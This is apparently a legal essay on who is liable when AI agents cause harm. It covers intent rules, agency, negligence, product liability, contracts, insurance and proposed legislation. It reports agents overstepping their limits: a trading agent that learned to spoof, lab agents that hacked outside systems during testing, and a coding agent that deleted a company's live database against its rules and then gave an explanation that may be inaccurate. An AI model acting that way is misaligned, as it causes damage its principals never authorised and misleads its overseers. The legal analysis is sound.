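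In US futures markets, spoofing means making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone accepts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to violate this rule. For shares, the main ban on manipulation covers trading that moves a price "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell. Both rules depend on why someone placed the orders, but at this firm no person decided to place them.

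Human spoofers have used software too, but they left evidence of what they wanted. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the futures spoofing law, hired a programmer to build his trading software, and the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. The small firm, by contrast, asked only for a good price. Its records might show that the agent cancelled nearly every large order, which would be strong evidence against a human trader. But this pattern shows only what the agent did, not that anyone at the firm intended it. The firm's position changes if a manager notices the pattern and leaves the agent running.

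### Looking for intent in whoever set the goal

This approach works when the instruction already contains the forbidden result, as in Coscia's case. It also works against wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court treats as knowledge if the person believed there was a high probability of a fact and deliberately avoided learning it. A manager who reads that agents can teach themselves to spoof and then turns off the agent's logs would be at risk of being found wilfully blind.

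But most people give agents lawful goals. If wanting a result meant intending every method of reaching it, an office manager who asked an assistant for cheap ink would be guilty of any fraud the assistant committed to get it. OpenAI's case is a closer call because it asked its models to hack. Criminal law can transfer intent from one victim to another, as when someone shoots at one person and hits another. However, OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test systems, so it had no guilty intent to transfer.

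There may also be no person whose intent could be examined. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan observes, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in a position of responsibility.

### How far recklessness helps

A person can be reckless about an agent without knowing what it will do, so rules that accept recklessness cover more cases than rules that require intent. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that negligence does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, but federal appeals courts accept a severe kind of recklessness, in which the defendant knew of the danger or it was too obvious to miss. The CFTC has a similar rule that expressly covers reckless deception. If the trading firm tested its agent, saw it cancel nearly every large order and released it anyway, either regulator would have a reasonable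 case. Criminal securities fraud is harder to prove, because the prosecution must show that the defendant acted wilfully.

The CFAA also has a provision on recklessly damaging computers. Cohen and colleagues think a company could face liability under it for disabling a capable model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. But the provision still requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation, and only the damage can be reckless. It would therefore have fit Morris, but it does not cover a break-in that nobody intended.

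Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for failing to lock the cage. The common law is stricter: someone who keeps a tiger must normally pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked. But this rule is about compensation and does not make the owner a criminal.

Above the Law objects that OpenAI's test did not look like criminal recklessness. Developers normally remove safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is, and OpenAI had tried to keep the models contained. Punishing such tests could also lead companies to run fewer of them. Measuring danger is a good reason to remove safeguards, but it does not excuse an insecure test environment. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the environments that humans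 had built. Kajunju's point about repetition is strongest here, because a company that ran a similar test in October with the same kind of weakness could hardly call the risk unknown.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and who approved them. Such a record can show that a company took care, but if it lists a weakness that nobody fixed, it may also be the best evidence that the company knew about the weakness.

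### Using the programmer's knowledge

The Singapore judges in *Quoine v B2C2* looked at what the programmer knew, because his trading software always did what he had written. That approach suits an ordinary algorithm, but the developer of a learning agent may know only that it will repeat whatever earns money. Even when a human designed the feature at issue, it can be hard to hold the programmer liable. US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for a trader who admitted spoofing. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

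In a large company, the knowledge may also be spread among several people. One engineer might know that a test environment has a weak link, while another knows that the model is good at finding weak links. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury combine what a bank's employees knew separately, but other courts have been reluctant to infer an intent to deceive from facts that no single person had put together.

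### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would not require a guilty mind in these cases. They argue that people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would also have to act reasonably. The trading firm would be liable if it failed to take a precaution that a careful firm would have taken, such as testing its agent for spoofing or limiting cancelled orders.

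Ayres and Balkin argue that when the law requires proof of what someone was thinking, it does so to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for instance, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making online threats had some awareness of how threatening his messages were. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of a mistaken prosecution. Software has no such freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason for its users to benefit from the same rule.

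The proposal is much more attractive for damages and regulators' fines than for serious crimes, where an engineer who misjudged a test environment could go to prison for what the software did. Carelessness is a weak basis for a long sentence. Courts also cannot adopt all of the proposal themselves where a statute says "intentionally".

Legislators could remove the intent requirement for violations involving AI, and some have tried. Ayres and Balkin point to a 2023 Senate bill that would have replaced intent with strict liability for securities violations involving AI, unless the person had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It did not pass. In autumn 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would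 cover developers who lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known (an objective standard), that their agent could hack.

Gervais and Nay would keep the intent requirement and apply it to the machine's behaviour. They point to experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a given rule should treat such conduct as intentional. This approach fits the spoofing agent quite well, since its orders made sense only as a deception, but it fits the break-ins less well. After a similar incident, UK government testers could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's models might have a defence, because they had been told that they were in a simulation. Under Ayres and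 Balkin's approach, a court could ask whether Anthropic had checked the connection, without having to decide what the models understood.

### Which rules keep their force

The gap is widest where a rule depends on purpose and disappears where it depends only on what happened.

| Rule | State of mind required | Liability if no human knew what the agent was doing |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA ban on unauthorised access | Intent | Unlikely |
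| US ban on spoofing in futures markets | Intent to cancel the order | Unlikely |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 on securities fraud | Intent or severe recklessness | Only if releasing the agent was reckless |
| Parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, on fraud in selling securities | Negligence | Yes, if the firm was careless |
| FTC Act ban on deceptive practices | None | Yes |
| EU ban on market manipulation | None in the basic definition | Yes, though some penalties require fault |

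The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The small firm's agent placed such orders, so a European regulator could start from the orders themselves. An American regulator would have to argue about what people at the firm were thinking, unless it could use a rule that requires only carelessness.

California took a similar approach to avoid proving intent when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state does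 not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, but it could have to prove intent if it argued that OpenAI's conduct was unfair competition because it violated a hacking law. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

Even when a rule doesn't require intent, intent can affect the size of the penalty. A company whose agent copies a photograph without permission may infringe copyright even if nobody there knew. But a US court can award up to $150,000 per work only if the infringement was wilful, and Ayres and Balkin point out that a language model cannot wilfully infringe anything.

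## Who is liable when an agent causes harm?

Liability for harm caused by an AI agent depends as much on the kind of loss as on who was careless. A person physically injured by an agent can often sue the companies behind it for negligence or for selling a defective product. A business that loses only money or data usually has to rely on its contracts, which may leave it with most of the loss.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

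In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, in about nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent found a token that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses, but the company did not know that the token also allowed deletions.

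The next day, a Saturday, people came to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway, which hosted the database, soon recovered all the data, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone making a claim now could therefore claim only the cost of the disruption.

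| Company | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer of the model, Claude Opus 4.6 | How the model was trained and generally behaves |
| Cursor | Maker of the coding agent | The agent's built-in instructions and tools, and when it asked for approval |
| Railway | Cloud host | What a token could do, and how quickly a deletion took effect |
| PocketOS | Deployer and user | The task, its own safety rules, where it kept tokens, and whether it had separate backups |
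| Car rental companies | PocketOS's customers | Any copies of bookings they kept themselves |

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Many people online blamed Crane (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). According to Tom's Hardware, Railway appeared to admit some fault. All three views are reasonable, because Cursor could have blocked the command, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach.

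### Did the agent have authority?

If a human contractor had deleted the database, a court applying agency law would look at what PocketOS had authorised. Actual authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require, such as paying for express delivery. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is authorised to spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight but spends $150. That agent owes the principal the extra $50.

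A contractor fixing a login problem in a test system might have authority to change test settings but not to delete live records, and would owe PocketOS compensation for deleting them. The AI agent also lacked authority, since its rules prohibited destructive commands unless requested, but it has no money to pay compensation. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had "violated every principle" it was given. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible but incorrect explanation of its behaviour. The logs of its commands would be more useful in court.

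Apparent authority could help Railway, just as it would probably help the ink shop enforce an order above the office's spending limit. Railway received a valid token belonging to PocketOS and treated the request like any other, so it can argue that PocketOS made the request look authorised. That would answer a claim that Railway deleted the data without permission, but not a claim that it should have designed a safer way to delete data.

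Riedl and Desai expected application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send each other requests, to act as a second firewall against agents' mistakes. They were writing about online shopping, where a seller checks the buyer's ability to pay and a bank can often reverse the charge. An API provides this protection only if someone has built in the relevant check, and Railway's API checked only that the token was valid before deleting the volume immediately.

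They also worry about loyalty, because a company can steer its shopping agent towards sellers that pay the company. Nothing suggests that the PocketOS agent served anyone else's interests. If Cursor had told it to favour a particular host, PocketOS would have a stronger complaint, though Cursor could reply that it sold software and never agreed to be a fiduciary. Riedl and Desai propose training agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose whom they represent. Disclosure might have helped here if Railway had required extra confirmation for requests from agents.

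### Why vicarious liability fits badly

An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee carefully. If a PocketOS engineer had carelessly deleted the database while fixing a login problem, PocketOS could not have defended itself by showing that it had hired well.

This rule applies only if an employee has committed a wrong. Software has no duty of care, so strictly speaking it cannot be negligent. A court that treats the agent as a tool would instead ask whether PocketOS was careless in using it. That is harder for the claimant to prove than if a person had done the same job. Similarly, replacing a clerk with an agent can remove the intent that a criminal case requires.

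A court could close this gap by treating the agent like an employee and asking whether a careful engineer would have run the command. Holding PocketOS liable on that basis would be fair to the rental companies, since PocketOS chose to use an agent and benefited from it. Holding Anthropic liable would be harder to justify, because it did not set the task and could not see PocketOS's systems. PocketOS might also argue that Cursor's service was more like an independent contractor, for whose actions employers are not usually liable.

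### When the vendor is the legal agent

A software company can be a legal agent, even though its software cannot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none. He alleges that he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. US laws against job discrimination apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent of" an employer.

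In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let a discrimination case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company was its customers' agent. Workday had argued that it was only a software vendor, but Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to it their "traditional function" of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview (Law and the Workplace, 2024). Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which don't require intent, only a practice that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage.

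No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim as a group. In June 2026, she allowed claims under California's discrimination law. That law can make Workday directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

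More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin has set a hearing for 9 March 2027.

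Workday also says that each employer's recruiters made the decisions. Evidence for this would weaken the theory that employers delegated those decisions to Workday. The court did not resolve this point in its 2024 ruling because it assumed that Mobley's allegations were true.

The ruling does little to help the car rental companies. Lin relied on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and no similar statute covers companies whose software deletes a customer's records. But Lin's reasoning could matter under other laws that cover agents, particularly where a vendor's software makes a decision that the customer would otherwise make.

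### Who was negligent?

A claimant can sue for negligence without classifying anyone as an agent. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm that the law compensates. Foreseeability matters to several of these elements. A court may find no duty if nobody could have expected harm to someone in the claimant's position, and it may find the harm too remote from the breach if a bizarre chain of events led to it.

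Defendants will describe the risk more narrowly than claimants. Cursor might say that nobody could have predicted that an agent would search an unrelated file for a token and use it to delete a volume. The rental companies would say it was predictable that a coding agent might delete important data. The broader claim is easy to prove here. Crane points to a case in December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran more commands anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes another deletion, reported in November 2026. As with the break-ins of summer 2026, repeated incidents make it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted the harm.

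In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Abungu, a research affiliate at the Institute for Law and AI, wants courts to use the broad version more often. Abungu imagines an agent that controls a home's devices and switches on the stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen that particular mistake. Abungu answers that developers choose to favour performance over predictability, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability.

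The proposal mainly concerns duty, because a judge who finds no duty can end a case before a jury hears it. In states where duty depends heavily on foreseeability, courts would accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution could still win.

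This change is modest and sensible, although Abungu somewhat overstates the reason for it. Unpredictability is not simply a design choice, because nobody knows how to make a highly capable model whose every action is predictable. But releasing such a model and connecting it to a stove is a choice, which is enough to justify a duty of care.

Other scholars think courts need less help. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the common view that AI makes existing tort law inadequate. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the developers of general-purpose models. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne doubts that negligence is enough if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. If an agent injures someone even though everyone took reasonable care, the injured person bears the loss under negligence law. That may be tolerable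 for a rare accident, but it is much harder to defend if companies profit from a risk they know will injure some people.

The PocketOS incident seems more like the result of carelessness than an unavoidable accident. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API did not. A claimant could use that difference to show that a safer design was practical before the incident. Railway changed the API afterwards, but US courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because doing so might discourage companies from making them.

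PocketOS would face similar questions. Crane says users could not narrow the token's powers and Railway gave no warning that they were so broad. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. If Abdelwahab is right, a jury could blame both companies. PocketOS also looks careless for relying on a single host for backups when its customers could not operate without its data.

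A jury can divide fault by percentage, as it did between Tesla and the driver in *Benavides*. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests looking at control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and how far the agent departed from its task. Anthropic seems the least exposed to liability on those factors, because Cursor and PocketOS decided how to use its model and Railway decided what the token could do.

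### Why the rental companies might still lose

Negligence law compensates people for physical injuries much more readily than it compensates businesses for financial losses. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship could not use it for about two weeks. The Supreme Court held that the company could not recover its lost profits from the dry dock. The rental companies are in a similar position because they lost the use of PocketOS's database when somebody damaged it.

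This is known as the economic loss rule. It prevents everyone who lost money from one mistake from suing over it, and encourages businesses to agree in their contracts who bears the risk. States apply it differently, and some recognise exceptions, such as when a defendant's work was meant to benefit a particular claimant. The rental companies could also argue that the deletion damaged their own property, but courts disagree about whether electronic data counts as property for this purpose. Abungu's proposal would not help them either, because it covers only personal injury.

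### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316, a 2025 statute, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". If a rental company sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not escape liability by saying, as Crane did, that the agent acted entirely on its own initiative.

Under the statute, defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability or blame someone else, so liability is not automatic. A developer barred from arguing that the agent chose to act as it did can argue instead that it could not have foreseen the harm, which is often nearly the same argument. The statute is still useful because it stops defendants from claiming that the agent's decision was an independent act that broke the causal link between their carelessness and the harm. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost, even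 though no such statute applied.

Connecticut has a narrower rule for employment. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that employers there have been barred since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Is an agent a product, and what makes it defective?

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer for a defective product without a contract between them. US law developed these rules for physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or information rather than a product, but that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

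A coding agent fits that reasoning fairly well, since the complaint would be that it deleted a database, not that it expressed a harmful idea. A claimant would still have to identify a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. The PocketOS agent does not fit this category easily, because it ran on the same model as other customers' agents and may have done what that model sometimes does.

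A design defect claim is more promising. The newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that an influential 1998 summary of US law moved these claims from strict liability towards a "risk-utility" test that resembles negligence. Under this test, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For Cursor, that design might be a fixed block on destructive commands that the model can't override, instead of a written instruction that the model can fail to follow.

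It is harder to prove that an agent's design is unreasonable when its behaviour varies. If the same task leads to a deletion once in 50,000 attempts, one deletion is weak evidence against the design. The claimant would need test results or incident records showing how often the agent fails, how serious the failures are, and how much safer an alternative design would be. The developer holds most of that evidence. But the claimant might not need a precise failure rate if a simple confirmation step would have stopped nearly every deletion.

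A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted its backups, but Crane called this warning "buried". Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could "alter or destroy production environments", so PocketOS could argue that the advertising weakened any warning. But the economic loss rule applies to product liability too, and might defeat all of these claims if the only harm was lost business.

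### The EU's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, so claimants need not argue that software is a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have put them into national law. Older products remain under the previous directive.

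Liability does not depend on carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning or gain new features after release. A developer that keeps control over a product through updates can also be liable for a defect that appears later. These rules suit AI agents because a developer may change how an agent behaves long after a customer buys it.

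The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

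Suppose an agent in Paris deletes a family's photographs while tidying a laptop. The family could claim, because the directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use professionally. They might have no loss to claim for, however, if they could restore the photographs from a backup for free. The law professor who lost a syllabus could not claim, because those files were for work. Neither could PocketOS or the rental companies, because only natural persons can claim.

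The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to most private property. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A wrong purchase, a rejected job application and a day's lost car rentals fall outside it, though other national or EU laws may apply. The directive therefore changes liability much more for an agent that controls a stove than for most agents that handle business accounts.

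### How contracts move the loss

The rental companies' best claim is probably against PocketOS for breach of contract. If PocketOS promised to keep their records available, the companies would not have to prove carelessness, and the agent's autonomy would not excuse a breach. But business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's total liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year.

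As a simplified example of how these caps work, suppose the deletion costs ten rental companies $5,000 each and PocketOS another $30,000, for a total of $80,000. Each rental company pays PocketOS $300 a month, and PocketOS pays Cursor $100 a month and Railway $200. Every contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, and every supplier breached its contract.

| Company | Most it must pay under the caps | Loss it is left with |
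|---|---|---|
| Ten rental companies | $0 | $14,000 |
| PocketOS | $36,000 to the rental companies | $62,400 |
| Cursor | $1,200 to PocketOS | $1,200 |
| Railway | $2,400 to PocketOS | $2,400 |

PocketOS bears most of the loss because its customers pay it much more than it pays its suppliers. If PocketOS's contracts excluded lost profits, the rental companies might bear more of it. Anthropic pays nothing in this example because PocketOS bought the agent from Cursor.

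Courts usually enforce these caps between businesses, but many states won't enforce them for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. That gives claimants a reason to allege something worse than an ordinary mistake. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide in July 2024, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to a small fraction of that. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. Crane's list of earlier incidents could support a similar claim against Cursor, though Cursor would have a good defense if it had tried to fix the problem.

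An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's costs, can shift the loss further. Software companies often require customers to indemnify them against claims arising from the customer's use. If a rental company managed to sue Railway or Cursor, PocketOS might have to pay for the defence. Hiring software raises the same issue, and Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* predicts that *Mobley* will lead to disputes between vendors and employers over who must reimburse whom.

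These terms do not bind outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to limit OpenAI's liability for a break-in, so it would be in a better position than PocketOS. *OpenAI Faces First Lawsuit Over Rogue AI Agents That Hacked Hugging Face* (Gil, 2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, not Hugging Face, filed the first suit specifically over that attack. The nonprofit says it had to divert staff time to respond. Contract terms also offer much less protection against claims for physical injury, and companies cannot use them to exclude liability under the EU directive.

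### What insurance might leave out

PocketOS could insure against some of its loss, but it would need the right policy. General liability insurance covers injury and damage to tangible property, which standard US policies define to exclude electronic data. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI, which would probably include harm caused by an agent built on a language model.

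A cyber policy is more likely to cover lost data and interrupted business. But some cyber policies pay only after a security breach, and the insurer could argue there was none because PocketOS's own agent used a valid token. A policy that also covers accidental system failures would be better, though it might not pay for the first several hours of an outage. PocketOS would need professional liability insurance for claims by the rental companies, and some insurers have drafted broad AI exclusions for those policies too.

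*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Douglas) explains that unpredictable AI failures make foreseeability and causation difficult for insurers to assess. Insurers that cannot price this risk have a reason to exclude it from coverage.

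*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues that insurance can encourage safer development if safer companies pay lower premiums. It also points out that demand for insurance often depends on who is legally liable. In the example above, Cursor's liability to PocketOS is capped at $1,200, so Cursor has little reason to insure against that claim. PocketOS has a much stronger reason to buy insurance, but it cannot lower its premium by redesigning Cursor's agent or Railway's API.

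## Should lawmakers rely on existing rules or write new ones?

Existing rules can deal with most of the harm that AI agents cause, but they do much less to ensure that people can find out whose agent acted and what authority it had. New legislation would be most useful for closing that gap. The main federal bill on agents would help people find out both, but it would not settle who pays for an accidental error, such as the ink assistant's $800 order when its limit was $80.

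### The case for existing law

Regulators and injured people can already use consumer protection, product liability and discrimination law against the companies behind an agent, and courts have spent decades interpreting those laws. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Agentic AI Is New* (2025), calls it "a fool's errand" to draft new bodies of law for every advance in AI.

AI companies tend to agree. At a panel covered in TechTarget's *AI companies claim existing rules can govern agentic AI*, Erica Finkle, Meta's AI policy director, said that consumer protection law, contracts and industry-specific rules can serve as guardrails for agents. A.J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere also wanted to start with existing law, but accepted that new laws might be needed to fill some gaps.

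These companies would have fewer new duties if legislators did nothing, but some of their critics also trust existing law. Paul Ohm, the law professor who compared reports of OpenAI's break-ins to a confession, told the same Senate hearing that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Herbosch wants only targeted changes to tort law, such as treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect (The Regulatory Review).

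Laws written for a particular technology can also age badly. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act's technical definition of an autodialler probably doesn't cover AI agents that send texts. The same Act's ban on unwanted calls with an "artificial" voice has aged much better, because it doesn't depend on how the machine works. New rules for agents could last too if Congress avoided tying them to how the agents work.

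Perkins Coie acknowledges that existing law may not determine who bears the risk when an agent buys too much, and expects contracts to settle the question. That is reasonable for large companies that negotiate with each other. But in the ink example, the office had to accept the assistant's standard terms, and the shop has no contract with the assistant's developer.

### Where existing rules fall short

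Some old laws apply to agents in ways Congress never chose. A law against mass robocalls also covers a student's AI assistant that phones a plumber's mobile. The federal hacking law may apply to a shopping agent that runs on its developer's servers but not to one that runs in the customer's browser. And where a rule requires intent, an agent can do what the rule forbids without anyone having broken it.

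Courts can correct some of this, but they decide one dispute at a time. Amazon waited nine months for an appeals court's opinion on Perplexity's agent, and the opinion covers one product and rests on limited evidence.

A court also cannot help a claimant who doesn't know whom to sue, or recover a record that nobody kept. Scott Shambaugh could not tell who ran the agent that attacked him in a blog post. A bank investigating a disputed card payment may be unable to see what the customer asked her agent to buy. No general US law requires agents to identify who runs them or to keep a record of their instructions.

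### Rules that expect a human to approve

Eli Clemens of the Center for Data Innovation complains instead that rules written for humans will slow down useful agents. Clemens points out that businesses in healthcare, food and finance must follow purchasing rules that assume a human authorised each transaction. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives of public companies to certify their internal controls, and Clemens says it is unclear whether an agent's settings and logs would satisfy that requirement. A cautious company might make an employee approve every order, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

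The law in these examples is more unclear than prohibitive. The EU's payment rules are a more definite obstacle, because a bank may demand a fingerprint that an agent cannot supply. Before removing such a requirement, a regulator should ask what problems the human was there to catch. If the office manager had needed to approve the ink order, she would probably have noticed the $800. Clemens's proposal would only update particular rules, leaving existing principles on fraud and consent largely in place.

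### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though a senator could reintroduce it.

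The bill sets conditions on a user's right to appoint an agent on large platforms. Under the June discussion draft, published by the U.S. Senate, the user's authorisation must be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". The agent must keep real-time records of its actions, show them to the user on request and follow the user's directions. Its provider cannot remove these duties in its terms of service. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would find or write technical standards that let a platform check who an agent is, what it may do and whether the user has withdrawn permission. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, confirms that the introduced bill kept the standards and an FTC registry of trusted agents.

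None of this would have applied to the ink order if the assistant had bought from the shop's own website, because the draft Act covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers. If the assistant had bought on Amazon and the new standards had let Amazon see the $80 limit, Amazon could have rejected the order. If Amazon had accepted it anyway, the records would have helped the office prove that Amazon knew the assistant had exceeded its authority.

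The office might still not get its money back. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft bill does not divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent makes a mistake. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but gives them no right to sue. It also attributes an agent's violations to its provider only if they form a "pattern or practice", so one bad order might not count. The draft leaves part of the problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake".

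The bill would not fully resolve the dispute over Perplexity's Comet either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill covers agents that use a separate entrance to the platform and does not address agents that operate the user's own browser. Platforms would have to build and maintain that entrance, though they could charge reasonable fees for heavy use. Agent providers could not use customers' data for advertising, so some would probably charge subscription fees.

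The most serious objection is that the technology isn't ready. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) argues that nobody can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted. If the assistant buys from an expensive shop, an auditor might struggle to tell whether it misjudged what the office wanted or its developer is taking a commission. Goodman also warns that the registration system may assume too much independence at the FTC, because the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies.

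The objection about records is strong when someone suspects disloyalty. It matters much less for ordinary mistakes, because a log showing an $80 limit and an $800 order is useful even if it doesn't explain the assistant's reasoning.

### Registering agents

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, proposes registering and identifying autonomous agents. To operate as a company, a business must already register and name someone who can receive legal papers. A similar register for agents would let a website or an injured person trace an agent to someone responsible for it.

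Registration would have made no difference to the ink order, because the shop already had the office's name, address and card. It would have been much more useful to Shambaugh, or to a regulator trying to find out who controls an agent's cryptocurrency wallet.

But people who want to hide will not register. A register works only if websites, banks and other businesses turn unregistered agents away, and that would burden many harmless users. The discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so a student who wrote her own shopping assistant would have to register with the FTC before it could use a large platform's new access point for agents. Journalists who use automated tools to investigate a platform might have to reveal themselves to that company.

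The UK can require a named company for each self-driving car because the car needs approval before it can be used, but anyone can download a model and run an agent at home without approval. It would make sense for a register of agents to start with those whose owners are hard to find, although those are also the hardest to force onto it.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

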